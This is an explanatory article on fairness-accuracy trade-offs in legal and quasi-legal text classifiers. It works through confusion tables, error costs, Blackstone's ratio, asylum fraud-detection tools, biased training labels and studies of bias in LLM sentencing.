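# Fairness and accuracy in legal text classification: what is at stake when errors differ between groups

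## What legal text classifiers do and how they are scored

Legal text classification uses a computer program to assign a category to a legal document. The category may be the subject of a judgment, the human right that a state violated, or the outcome of an appeal. Government departments and online platforms use similar programs to sort benefit claims, asylum statements and reported posts. This is called quasi-legal classification, and it also affects people's rights and duties. In both settings, developers train and score the program, called a classifier, against labels, which are the answers recorded in the data, such as the court's actual ruling. Whether those answers are right is a separate problem. A classifier's errors may fall more heavily on some groups than on others, and narrowing that difference can reduce accuracy. In law, both unequal errors and lower accuracy can deprive someone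 of liberty, protection or money.

### The main tasks

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. A classifier for this court takes the numbered paragraphs that set out the facts of a case and predicts which Convention articles, if any, the state violated. This task is called legal judgment prediction. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) quotes one such paragraph, which records an applicant's claim that police officers beat him after his arrest and again during questioning. The claim points to Article 3, the prohibition of torture. The paper's own model has a slightly easier task, predicting the articles that applicants *allege* a state violated. The paper argues that the facts usually suffice for this, while the ruling depends heavily on earlier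 cases.

*FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for fairness in legal text processing, uses more than 85,000 decisions of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, written in German, French or Italian. From the facts of each case, a model predicts whether the outcome of the appeal was "approval" (in whole or in part) or "dismissal". *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments* (2025) includes a case in which an employer appealed after a cantonal court found that its stated reasons for sacking a worker were not the real ones. The background included a complaint of bullying. The model predicted "dismissal" with a score of 0.71, but the correct label was "approval".

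Sorting opinions by subject is a lower-stakes task. The US Supreme Court's opinions fall into 14 or 15 broad issue areas, such as Criminal Procedure or Civil Rights. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a language model from the publisher Thomson Reuters, gives the example of an opinion on how backpay awards are taxed, which belongs under Federal Taxation.

Outside the courts, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a classifier on the messages that people on Universal Credit, a state benefit, send through their online accounts. A claimant might write, for example, that they have no food and nowhere to sleep. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, the classifier predicts whether a message may indicate a risk of harm and flags it to staff if so. A second tool, described in DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, processes about 25,000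 scanned letters a day and flags people who may need urgent help.

Classifiers can predict asylum decisions or sort them by their content. *SIDU-TXT* (2024) trained a model to predict decisions in Danish asylum cases. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) used a language model to sort Canadian refugee decisions by whether the person had claimed protection late. The possible outputs included "late", "timely" and "unclear".

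On a social media platform, a classifier takes a reported post and a rule, and outputs yes or no for whether the post breaks the rule. A post that repeats a racial insult to condemn it is hard to classify, because only its wording fits the rule.

### How a text becomes a category

Much of the research on these tasks uses an encoder, a neural network that turns text into numbers. BERT, from 2018, is the best known. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. Successive layers of the network adjust those numbers in the light of the surrounding tokens, so that "charge" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about a crime and in one about a fee. The network then condenses everything into a single list, *d*, for the whole document. A final layer turns *d* into a score between 0 and 1 for each category *k*:

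$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_k \cdot d + b_k)}}$$

Here $w_k$ and $b_k$ are numbers the network learns for that category. The formula suits human rights cases, where a state may have violated several articles at once. When exactly one category is right, a related formula makes the scores add up to 1.

Developers train the encoder in two stages. They first hide words in a vast amount of text and train the network to fill them in. They then fine-tune it on thousands of labelled cases, adjusting its parameters to reduce the average error across all the cases. A group that supplies few of the cases has little effect on that average.

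BERT accepts only 512 tokens at a time, and court documents are often much longer. The median opinion is 5,552 tokens in the Supreme Court collection that Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski (2025) used in *Large-Language Memorization During the Classification of United States Supreme Court Cases*. To get around the limit, the FairLex models encode each paragraph separately and pass the results through a second encoder that relates the paragraphs to one another.

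A prompted large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can do the task without labelled cases. The user gives it the document and an instruction, or prompt, describing the task and the permitted answers. The model generates a text answer, and ordinary software extracts the category from it. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released in March 2026, the facts of recent cases on freedom of expression. They asked for a written assessment of up to 1,000 words and a yes or no on whether the state had violated Article 10. In one case, *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a prison had withheld internet printouts that a prisoner's wife sent him. He said they contained physiotherapy exercises and material on real-estate management. The model answered yes, but the court had found no violation, accepting among other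 things that checking large volumes of loose printouts could overwhelm prison staff.

Fine-tuning has tended to beat prompting in direct comparisons. In *LAMUS* (2026), a study that sorts sentences from US court opinions by their role in the argument, a small open model reached 85% accuracy after fine-tuning and 76% when prompted to reason step by step. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that fine-tuned encoders matched or beat prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four general, non-legal benchmarks at much lower cost. Large language models can also be fine-tuned. Ortega and colleagues got their best result on 15 Supreme Court topics, 82% accuracy, by adding a classification layer to DeepSeek, a large language model, and fine-tuning it. An encoder trained on legal text reached 79%. These comparisons leave out the strongest models of late 2026, so they are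 weak evidence about what prompting can do now. Still, the ten large models that Chen and colleagues compared in 2026 scored only about 68 to 74 out of 100 on a set of legal classification tasks.

An encoder outputs a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which that score triggers an action. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) reports that DWP's message tool flags a message as urgent when its weight is over "the chosen threshold". In the Swiss appeal, the scores were 0.71 for dismissal and 0.29 for approval, so the usual threshold of 0.5 wrongly predicted dismissal. A legal aid office that picked out every appeal with an approval score above 0.25 would have caught this one, probably along with many hopeless ones. Lowering a threshold finds more of the real cases but raises more false alarms. Users of a language model that answers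 only yes or no have no threshold to adjust.

Researchers sometimes avoid the choice. Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, forecast the next events in criminal cases from clerks' notes and other case data. They count the *k* highest-scoring outcomes as the prediction, where *k* is the number of outcomes that occurred. They acknowledge that this inflates the result, because nobody knows *k* in advance.

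### Scoring the output

Suppose a benefits office tests a tool of the DWP kind on 1,000 messages, of which 100 are truly urgent. (The figures are invented.) A confusion table sets the tool's output against the labels:

| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 80 | 20 |
| Not urgent | 90 | 810 |

The 20 urgent messages without a flag are false negatives, and the 90 harmless messages with one are false positives. Four common scores follow directly:

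| Score | Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of all outputs is right? | (80 + 810) / 1,000 | 89% |
| False-positive rate | What share of harmless messages gets a flag? | 90 / 900 | 10% |
| False-negative rate | What share of urgent messages gets none? | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Precision | What share of flags is right? | 80 / 170 | 47% |

Accuracy is the most familiar of these measures and the easiest to misread. A tool that never flagged anything would be right about all 900 non-urgent messages, giving it 90% accuracy, a point better than the tool in the table. Macro-F1 reduces this problem by scoring each category separately and taking the plain average, so the rare category counts as much as the common one. A category's F1 score is twice the number of correct outputs, divided by that same figure plus the false positives and false negatives. For "urgent"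 it is 160 / (160 + 90 + 20), or 59 on a scale of 100; for "not urgent" it is 1,620 / (1,620 + 20 + 90), or 94. The tool in the table therefore has a macro-F1 of 76, compared with 47 for the tool that never flags anything.

The same problem appears in real results. GPT-5.4's answers matched the human rights court's rulings in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the prompt. But the court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases (77%), and as Raina and colleagues point out, a program that always answered "violation" would have been as accurate as two of their three prompts. That program's macro-F1 would be 44.

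A classifier can also have high precision without having a low false-negative rate. In the Canadian refugee study, a larger model's answers on 600 decisions served as the benchmark for a smaller model. About 95% of the claims that the smaller model labeled "late" were also late in the benchmark. But the smaller model found only 37 of the benchmark's 46 late claims, a false-negative rate of about 20%. It labeled most of the other nine "unclear", which is a less serious error than "timely" if a person then reviews the unclear claims.

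Now split the 1,000 messages by who wrote them. Say 900 come from people writing in their first language and 100 from people writing in their second:

| | First language | Second language | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, flag | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Urgent, no flag | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Not urgent, flag | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Not urgent, no flag | 737 | 73 | 810 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 77% | 89% |
| False-positive rate | 9% | 19% | 10% |
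| False-negative rate | 16% | 60% | 20% |
| Precision | 51% | 19% | 47% |
| Macro-F1 | 79 | 56 | 76 |

The tool misses six of the ten urgent messages from second-language writers, but overall accuracy barely reflects this. If it missed all ten, overall accuracy would fall only from 89.0% to 88.6%. This is why Chalkidis and colleagues report macro-F1 for each group in FairLex. Scores for small groups are imprecise, though. With only ten urgent messages, each one changes the false-negative rate by ten points, so the office would want many more before trusting the 60% rate.

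### The trade-off and its frontier

A fairness-accuracy trade-off exists when the only way to make a classifier fairer is to make it less accurate, or the reverse. To talk about it at all, one has to pick a measure of fairness. Several formal measures compete, and for this sketch the gap between the two groups' false-negative rates will do. The office has three hypothetical models on offer, and model X is the one above:

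| Model | Accuracy | Gap in false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| X | 89% | 44 points |
| Y | 86% | 15 points |
| Z | 84% | 30 points |

Model Z is less accurate than Y and has a larger gap, so there is no reason to choose it if only these two measures matter. Choosing between X and Y means weighing a gap 29 points smaller against accuracy three points higher. X and Y make up the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of models for which neither measure can improve without the other getting worse.

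An office already running Z faces no trade-off yet, since switching to Y would raise accuracy and narrow the gap between groups. The claim that fairness reduces accuracy therefore needs evidence that the starting model was on the frontier, meaning that no available model did better on both measures. Better training data might still produce a fourth model that beats all three. The gap also doesn't show how often a model misses urgent messages overall, which the sketch leaves out. A model that overlooked 60% of urgent messages in both groups would have a gap of zero but serve both groups badly.

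### Advising, sorting and deciding

The harm an error does depends on how the output is used. Some tools are only advisory, such as the model Rosen and Culotta built to help court observers and oversight bodies understand how a city's criminal courts make decisions. If it wrongly predicts that the court will set bond, an observer may waste time on the wrong file, but the defendant's case is unaffected.

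DWP's message tool sorts messages by flagging those that need quick attention. Case managers can remove a flag, or add one by hand, after reviewing the message. A false positive therefore takes some staff time, but a false negative is harder to correct because staff rely on the flag to notice a message quickly. If the tool fails to flag a message from a claimant with no food, the claimant waits in the ordinary queue, and a manager can correct the error only after opening the message for some other reason.

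A tool's output is a decision if it changes a person's position by itself, whatever the tool's owner calls it. In 2024 the Work Rights Centre, a British charity, challenged DWP in a legal letter that Public Law Project (2024) published. The charity alleged that payments on some Universal Credit claims flagged for review were suspended before the reviewing team had looked at the claims properly. If so, the flag was in effect a decision, and a false positive that should have taken an official a few minutes to clear left a claimant without benefit money until someone reviewed the file.

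## Working out what an error costs and who bears it

Suppose an online shop uses a classifier to sort product reviews into positive and negative, and it misclassifies 20% of reviews by second-language writers and 10% of everyone else's. Second-language writers' opinions then count for less in the star ratings, and the shop may stock the wrong products. If a benefits office's fraud filter has the same error rates, honest claimants who write in a second language are twice as likely to have a payment suspended. There are several reasons to take the legal case more seriously, and some are stronger than others.

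### Why the same gap matters more in law

Misclassifying a legal text can be more serious than misreading a review, partly because police, bailiffs and border officers enforce legal results. A reviewer can ignore the mistake, but someone who ignores a removal order may be detained. Enforcement isn't the only reason, since losing a job offer from a private employer may hurt more than a small court fine. A government that imposes a loss on someone also owes them a stronger justification than a shop owes a reviewer. How much this matters depends on who uses the output, since nobody is jailed because of an advisory forecast like Rosen and Culotta's.

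Some legal losses are also permanent. GAO's *Asylum* (2015), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes two errors the government can make in asylum decisions. It may return someone with a genuine claim to a country that persecutes them, or it may accept a fraudulent claim, which lets the person stay, apply for some federal benefits and seek citizenship. The government can't undo a killing that follows a deportation, but it can revoke a wrongful grant of asylum. It ended the asylum status of 374 people for fraud between fiscal years 2010 and 2014.

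Most legal losses are less final than that. An office can repay a benefit and a court can overturn a conviction. But a late repayment doesn't undo an eviction that has already happened, and an appeal helps only people who know they can bring one and have the time, the language skills and often the lawyer to do it. If a classifier errs most on people who lack these things, appeals will correct a smaller share of the errors made against them. As a result, the gap that remains after appeals could be wider, in relative terms, than the one the developers measured.

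A claimant can't choose another welfare department the way a dissatisfied shopper can choose another shop, so the department doesn't lose customers when its service is bad. Voters and courts put pressure on it instead, though small groups have few votes and asylum seekers have none. Many private services are hard to leave too, so this lack of choice distinguishes law more clearly from ordinary retail than from, say, a dominant payment company.

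Equality before the law is part of what courts are for, so a court that treats like cases differently according to who brings them is failing at its own task. Chalkidis and colleagues build their benchmark on this idea, arguing that equality under the law requires language technology to carry roughly the same risk of error whatever a person's gender, race or nationality. On this view, a gap in error rates between groups is a harm in addition to the errors themselves. The argument doesn't cover every gap the benchmark measures, because the benchmark also compares areas of law, and a classifier that does worse on criminal appeals than on civil ones isn't obviously treating anyone as a lesser citizen.

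Finally, past decisions become training data. Chalkidis and colleagues warn that models can carry old bias into new decisions and increase its effect "exponentially". They did not measure this effect, since their experiments use fixed collections of past cases. Bias compounds only if officials follow the model's output at least sometimes and developers retrain on the resulting decisions. Shops have such feedback loops too, but they learn of many of their mistakes when customers return goods. An immigration agency probably seldom learns what happened to someone it removed, so a wrongful refusal is likely to stay in its records as correct.

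These reasons are somewhat weaker in content moderation. The company usually acts on its own authority, can restore a post, and doesn't exist to provide equality before the law. The author can publish elsewhere. But a post about an election is of little use if the company restores it after polling day, a trader whose customers are all on one platform can't easily leave, and governments sometimes order removals. The feedback loop may even be stronger than in court, because platforms remove huge numbers of posts and can quickly retrain on those removals.

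In legal research, a lawyer reads the results and can discard a bad one. Chalkidis and colleagues nevertheless object to speeding up research at the expense of fairness. They have a point where errors favor one side. A search tool that often missed precedents helpful to tenants would weaken tenants' cases, and discarding bad results wouldn't recover the missing ones. Topic sorting is the least worrying use. If a program files a decided Supreme Court opinion under Economic Activity instead of Civil Rights, a scholar's count is off by one. The program would need closer scrutiny if a court used it to send new appeals down a fast track.

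### Errors of unequal weight

Accuracy counts every error the same, but criminal law does not. Let a wrongful acquittal cost 1 and a wrongful conviction cost *r*. If the probability that a defendant is guilty is *p*, convicting has an expected cost of $(1-p)r$ and acquitting has an expected cost of $p$. Convicting is the cheaper choice only when

$$p > \frac{r}{1+r}$$

The threshold is 50% when *r* = 1 and 91% when *r* = 10. Choosing a model on accuracy alone in effect sets *r* to 1.

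Whether a false positive or a false negative is worse depends on the task. In a criminal court, a false "guilty" is usually worse than a false "not guilty", but with DWP's message tool, missing an emergency is worse than a false alarm. The errors also harm different people. A wrongful conviction harms the defendant and their family, while a wrongful acquittal may harm the victim and anyone the person goes on to hurt. Overpaying a benefit costs each taxpayer a tiny amount, but underpaying it can leave one household unable to pay its rent.

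Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, designed a criminal-case classifier to avoid wrongful convictions in particular. Most texts used for legal judgment prediction describe the facts as prosecutors see them, and most of the cases end in conviction. Models therefore tend to predict guilt. OBJECTION has one language model play two roles, judge and defense lawyer, without any extra training. The model first picks out who acted, against whom, what they physically did and what their state of mind was. The judge then takes three questions in order:

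1. Does the act meet the definition of a crime?
2. Did something such as self-defense justify it?
3. Does the defendant bear responsibility, or does insanity, for example, rule that out?

At each step the judge gives a provisional answer, the lawyer argues against it from the stated facts, and the judge answers again. If an answer clears the defendant, the process stops with an acquittal.

One of the Korean cases shows the effect. A 76-year-old man who had lost money at cards came back with a knife, threatened to kill the defendant and cut him. After someone took the knife away, the defendant pinned the man down, called the police twice and pressed a knee on his neck for about ten minutes until they arrived. The man died. The judge at first rejected self-defense, reasoning that the danger had passed. The lawyer replied that the man had kept struggling and threatening to kill, and that the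 restraint had lasted only until the police arrived. The judge then accepted self-defense.

Earlier work had trained and tested models on invented acquittals, created by rewriting the facts of Chinese criminal cases. Some of the rewrites are implausible. In one, a man chokes his wife until she stops reacting, supposedly to stop her from jumping off the building. A model may learn to recognize strange stories without learning when to acquit. Jeong and Lee therefore collected 3,412 real judgments from South Korean trial courts, 2,121 of them acquittals. They selected the acquittals by keyword, and a police investigator checked which of the three questions each one depended on.

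Their main measure is the false-guilty rate, the share of innocent defendants whom the model calls guilty. (Here "innocent" means that the court acquitted, sometimes only for lack of proof.) The false-not-guilty rate is the reverse error. The table gives the results on the Korean cases for four methods, all using the same small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Method | False-guilty rate | False-not-guilty rate |
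|---|---|---|
| LJPIV, the earlier method, fine-tuned with rewritten cases | 82.93% | 50.12% |
| Three questions and fact extraction, no lawyer | 84.49% | 9.99% |
| Debate-Feedback, a round-table debate between model outputs | 42.95% | 5.34% |
| OBJECTION | 16.69% | 31.29% |

The abstract highlights the fall from 82.93% to 16.69%. Both kinds of error fell in that comparison, so it involved no trade-off, but LJPIV was a weak baseline. Its false-guilty rate was only 9.29% on rewritten Chinese cases like those it had trained on. Jeong and Lee attribute its failure on the Korean cases to artificial cues in its training data. But the Korean cases also came from a different country with different law, so the test can't separate the two explanations. The closest comparison is with the same model without a lawyer. In that comparison, wrongful convictions fell by about four-fifths and wrongful acquittals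 roughly tripled.

A malfunction may explain some of that rise. OBJECTION wrongly acquitted 404 defendants, 370 of them at the first question. In about 68% of those 370 cases, the model's reasoning concluded that the act met the definition of a crime, but its final answer was no. Fixing this mismatch might remove many of the extra wrongful acquittals, but it might also bring back some wrongful convictions if the same mismatch produced some of the correct acquittals.

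The gains also depend on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, OBJECTION raised the false-guilty rate on the Korean cases from 36.73% to 46.39% and cut the false-not-guilty rate from 45.08% to 19.05%, the opposite of the intended trade-off. The false-guilty rate fell only slightly with GPT-4.1-mini, from 59.71% to 58.46%, and more with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 76.75% to 61.95%. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026, which might not need a lawyer or might respond to one very differently.

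### How many guilty for one innocent

The paper's first results, on rewritten Chinese cases, make the trade easier to see. Adding the lawyer cut the false-guilty rate from 53.21% to 10.71% and raised the false-not-guilty rate from 3.93% to 33.93%. Macro-F1 rose from 70 to 78, so the change looks like a plain improvement. But the scores imply that about half of the test defendants were innocent, and a real court may see far fewer. Suppose 20 defendants in 1,000 are innocent. (The 20 is an assumption; the rates come from the paper.)

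| | Without lawyer | With lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people convicted, of 20 | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| Guilty people acquitted, of 980 | 38.5 | 332.5 |
| All errors | 49.2 | 334.7 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 67% |

Wrongful convictions fall from about 11 to 2, while total errors rise from about 49 to 335. Convicting everyone would be 98% accurate, so accuracy is again a poor guide. Each innocent person spared costs about 35 extra acquittals of guilty people:

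$$\frac{0.3393-0.0393}{0.5321-0.1071}\times\frac{980}{20}\approx 35$$

Jeong and Lee open their paper with the English jurist William Blackstone's maxim, from the 1760s, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If the maxim is read as an exchange rate, 35 to 1 is too high. But the result depends heavily on the last fraction in the formula, the number of guilty defendants per innocent one. If about one defendant in 15 were innocent, the same tool would match Blackstone's ratio of 10 to 1, and if more were innocent, the ratio would be lower still. Nobody knows the true share, because courts cannot reliably identify which defendants are innocent.

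The trade-off also depends on which system OBJECTION replaces. If 20 of 1,000 defendants are innocent, the error rates from the Korean cases give about 15 extra acquittals per innocent person spared when OBJECTION replaces the same model without a lawyer. But Debate-Feedback made fewer errors of both kinds than that model, and replacing Debate-Feedback with OBJECTION gives about 48 extra acquittals per innocent person spared.

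Blackstone's number has no special authority. Benjamin Franklin preferred a hundred, and at that rate every one of these trades is worth making. A sensible rate would also vary with the charge, because a wrongful acquittal for shoplifting matters less than one for a string of violent assaults, and a wrongful fine matters less than a wrongful life sentence. Assault and bodily injury cases made up 42% of OBJECTION's wrongful acquittals on the Korean data, so the acquittals as a whole are more worrying than their number suggests.

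Some people hold that when the state punishes an innocent person, it commits a wrong that no number of correct convictions can justify. This is a strong reason to keep classifiers away from verdicts, but it helps less when choosing between two imperfect tools, because every tool that ever predicts guilt will sometimes be wrong about an innocent person.

Jeong and Lee defend their preference by arguing that a false conviction is irreversible and a false acquittal correctable. But in the United States, the Constitution generally bars a second trial after an acquittal, and courts do overturn convictions, though they can't give back the years in prison. A better defense is that they want the tool to help legal professionals notice innocence that others have overlooked, not to decide cases. In that role, if the tool outputs "not guilty" for a guilty person, a lawyer spends some time reading an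 extra file. Reading about 35 extra files to find one more innocent person might be well worth the time.

A ratio also doesn't show which innocent people are convicted. Two tools could each produce two wrongful convictions in 1,000 cases, with one tool's errors spread across the population and the other's concentrated in a small minority. Blackstone's rule doesn't distinguish between them. Jeong and Lee break down OBJECTION's errors by charge and by ground of acquittal, but not by any characteristic of the defendants.

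### Asylum Text Analytics

Errors must be counted before they can be weighed by group, and no such count is public for Asylum Text Analytics (ATA), a US immigration tool. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), handles asylum applications from people who aren't in removal proceedings. Applicants describe what happened to them in writing, in English. According to DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), ATA scans these narratives for "common language patterns" to find "plagiarism-based fraud". The inventory listed the tool as in operation and its techniques as including machine learning and clustering, which groups similar items, but didn't specify how similar two statements must be to count as a match.

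Large-scale asylum fraud does happen. GAO describes a New York investigation that led to charges against 30 people. USCIS and the immigration courts had granted asylum to 4,538 applicants associated with the attorneys and preparers in that case, although that association doesn't prove a claim false. At the time, USCIS kept asylum applications on paper, and officers had to look for repeated stories by hand. GAO recommended better tools, and in October 2018 USCIS demonstrated one. GAO doesn't name it, but the timing suggests it was ATA or a forerunner.

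Honest applicants may also share wording. *Asylum Text Analytics as an Algorithmic Silver Bullet* (Rud, 2023) draws on 17 months of fieldwork with a group that helps migrants apply for asylum. At the group's clinics, volunteers and attorneys helped applicants put their accounts on the form. Translators and interpreters also shape the English text, even though officials treat the applicant as its sole author. One translator might render the same phrase identically for dozens of people, or a clinic might teach its volunteers a standard way to begin. Neighbors who fled the same attack would also have similar stories. All of these could produce innocent matches, but this is an inference, because no published test shows how often ATA flags such statements.

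Differences between accounts may also cause problems. Rud quotes a former USCIS chief technology officer on flagging possible fraud when applicants' stories "don't align". At one clinic, an Afghan woman first said her kidnapped son had been gone for fifteen days, and later said a month. She was recalling a trauma in a foreign language and converting dates from another calendar. The volunteer asked more questions and helped her document the events. Software comparing the two versions of her story might detect only a contradiction.

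Refugees International's *Harvard Law Clinic and Jenner & Block LLP Sue for Information* raises a similar concern about people without lawyers. The advocacy group argues that what looks like a shared pattern may be an applicant doing their best with a form in a foreign language. That is plausible, but people with lawyers could instead be wrongly flagged more often, because law firms reuse templates and a statement that someone wrote alone might match nothing. Only error rates by language, nationality and type of help would show which groups are wrongly flagged more often. People filed 108,152 asylum applications in fiscal year 2014, so if the tool had scanned them all, each percentage point of false positives would have meant about 1,000 wrongly flagged applications.

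DHS does publish such figures for some tools. According to its inventory, even a simple model for checking fingerprint quality would catch 98% of the sets that the FBI rejects, but would require retaking prints in 11% of encounters. The entry for ATA gives no error rate, overall or by group. In December 2024 the Office of Rep. Grijalva (2024) released a letter in which members of Congress asked how the program deals with bias against applicants who aren't native English speakers.

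In December 2022, Refugees International filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the underlying records. It wanted to know how developers trained the tool to detect fraud, how officers used its reports, and how it affected different claimants, especially those who had no lawyer or did not speak English. It also said that USCIS had not said which applications the tool had screened. The group sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., on December 20, 2024, and the case went to Judge Ana C. Reyes (Law360, *Refugees International v. United States Citizenship and Immigration Services*, 2024). It is unclear whether the suit has forced the release of any records.

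A tool of this kind still appears to be in use, perhaps under another name. *What Employers Should Know About USCIS's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the immigration services company Alma, describes a "Sentence Similarity Model" in a more recent DHS inventory. The model compares digitized narratives in humanitarian applications and highlights similar language for officers. This description fits ATA closely, which suggests but does not confirm that the two are the same system. According to Alma, DHS presents the listed systems as decision support and leaves final decisions to human officers.

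Even so, a flag can harm an applicant if an officer acts on it without hearing the applicant's explanation. Frankel (2026), in a law review article, writes that USCIS uses AI tools to label more asylum applications frivolous, and that applicants who receive the label lose other rights besides asylum. Applicants would usually explain a suspicious match at the asylum interview. In July 2026, DHS's *Affirmative Asylum Referrals Without Interview* (2026), an interim final rule, provided for sending applicants to immigration court without one.

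The Center for Gender and Refugee Studies (CGRS) is among the lawyers challenging the rule in a lawsuit filed on August 19, 2026. Five days later, the plaintiffs asked the court to stay the rule. The complaint, CGRS's *Immigration Equality v. Mullin* (2026), argues that officials can't judge an application properly without an interview, because the applicant's testimony is the most critical evidence. CGRS's case summary, *Immigration Equality et al. v. Mullin* (2026), adds that immigration judges often end asylum applications without a hearing, so many people may never tell a judge their story before being ordered deported. If ATA flags feed into these referrals, which no public document establishes, an applicant with an innocent match could lose the chance to explain it.

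## Checking whether the labels deserve to be matched

Even if USCIS published an error rate for its text-matching tool, readers would need to know what counted as an error. For most legal classifiers, an error is a disagreement with an earlier decision by a judge or official, so if a model has "90% accuracy" on asylum cases, its predictions match past decisions nine times out of ten. Sometimes that is all the user needs. A lawyer advising a client, for example, needs to know how a court is likely to rule, even if prejudice affects the ruling. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) kept names and places in its case texts partly because judges know them too and some countries are notorious for violating particular rights.

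A tool that recommends or makes decisions needs correct labels. Past decisions can be unreliable labels because officials were biased or another judge would have ruled differently. The case texts cause a separate problem if someone wrote the "facts" after learning the outcome.

### When past decisions were biased

Suppose an office has decided 1,000 disability claims, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. In each group, 300 claims are valid and 200 are not. The officials' only errors were rejecting 90 valid claims from group B. Developers train one classifier, the imitator, on the original decisions and another, the corrected classifier, on the same decisions after reviewers have fixed the 90 wrong labels.

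Both classifiers reject 20 valid claims from group A and approve 20 invalid ones. They differ on group B:

| Group B claims | Number | Imitator approves | Corrected classifier approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, approved in the record | 210 | 190 | 196 |
| Valid, rejected in the record | 90 | 10 | 84 |
| Invalid, rejected in the record | 200 | 10 | 20 |

Over both groups, the scores come out like this:

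| | Imitator | Corrected classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the record | 92% | 84% |
| Truly correct outputs | 85% | 92% |
| Valid group A claims rejected | 7% | 7% |
| Valid group B claims rejected | 33% | 7% |

The correction seems to lower accuracy by eight points when measured against the recorded labels, but it raises accuracy by seven points when measured against the true ones. The apparent trade-off comes entirely from errors in the recorded labels.

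The fairness measures are also wrong. Among claims that officials approved, the imitator rejects 10% of group B's and 7% of group A's, a gap of three points, but the true gap is 27 points. The corrected classifier appears to favor group B because it approves 36% of group B's claims that officials rejected, compared with 10% of group A's.

There is a simple limit on how far the record can mislead. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong and there are only two possible outputs, then

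$$|\text{true accuracy} - \text{agreement with the record}| \le e$$

We can therefore tell from agreement scores which of two classifiers is better only if the scores differ by more than $2e$. In the example, $e$ is 9%, so a difference of less than 18 points isn't enough by itself to show which is better.

A real office doesn't know the truth, and a classifier that is simply bad will also disagree with the record. "The labels are biased" could excuse any loss of accuracy, so anyone who uses that argument needs evidence about the labels. (Trade-offs can also persist when the labels are sound.)

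Sargent and Weber (2021), in *Identifying biases in legal data*, looked for such evidence in narcotics and theft cases from Cook County, Illinois. They trained a model to imitate past decisions and called it the "typical" judge. They then trained "fair" judges on the same data under a constraint, such as demographic parity, which requires each group to receive a given result at the same rate. They measured bias as the difference between the two kinds of judge. The models used seven features rather than text, including the charge, the defendant's age, the judge and the arresting agency, to predict whether a defendant got a reduced charge or release without upfront payment.

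With logistic regression, a simple statistical model, the typical judge's rates of free release in theft cases differed by 10.3 points between demographic groups, and demographic parity reduced the gap to 0.4 points. With a more flexible model, the gap was only 2.6 points, or 2.3 under demographic parity, so the size of the "bias" depended heavily on how Sargent and Weber modeled the judge. The seven features also leave out criminal history and the strength of the evidence, either of which might lawfully explain part of a gap. And because Sargent and Weber chose not to measure accuracy, we can't tell from their results how much the constraint would reduce it.

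### Whether more accurate models copy more bias

If courts have been biased, a model that matches their decisions more closely might also show more bias. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) report this pattern for large language models that sentence defendants under Chinese criminal law.

The researchers started from 1,100 real judgments and 65 factors that should not normally affect a sentence. Some factors concern the defendant or victim, such as sex, religion or wealth, and others concern the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers changed one factor at a time, so the same case might appear with a male, a female and a non-binary defendant. The factors have 161 possible values in total, which makes 177,100 case descriptions. For some factors, the researchers excluded crimes where the law may treat the detail as relevant,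 such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They told each of 16 models to act as a judge and pass sentence. The main analysis covers 15 of the models at temperature 0, a setting that keeps random variation low.

Hu and colleagues use three measures. Inconsistency is the share of cases in which the sentence changes when the factor does. For bias, they fit a regression for each model and factor:

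$$\ln(S_{iv} + 1) = \alpha_v + \beta_i + \varepsilon_{iv}$$

Here $S_{iv}$ is the sentence in months for case $i$ with value $v$, $\beta_i$ captures everything else about the case, and $\alpha_v$ is the effect of the value compared with a reference such as "male". A model's bias score is the number of values with a statistically significant effect. The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, uses a similar regression to test whether a value moves the model's sentence closer to or further from the real one.

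With 96 comparisons and a 10% significance threshold, chance alone should produce about ten significant effects per model. Fourteen of the 15 models had between 19 and 39, and the other, LFM 40B, had 12.

Many of the effects are small, and their direction varies. GLM 4 gave women sentences about 3% shorter than men's in otherwise identical cases, while Qwen2.5 7B made them about 11% longer. This difference fits poorly with the paper's claim that the models tend to mirror the biases of human courts, including leniency toward women. Two of the most biased factors were the level of the court and whether the authorities had used a compulsory measure against the defendant. Higher courts generally hear more serious cases, which probably also involve compulsory measures more often. Models may have learned these correlations from decisions in which no judge was prejudiced.

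The average inconsistency reported by Hu and colleagues needs correcting. They put it at "over 15%" and then say this means around 18% of documents, but the figures in their results table average 20.6%, or 15.0% without the two least consistent models. The measure also doesn't separate random variation from real reactions to the changed detail.

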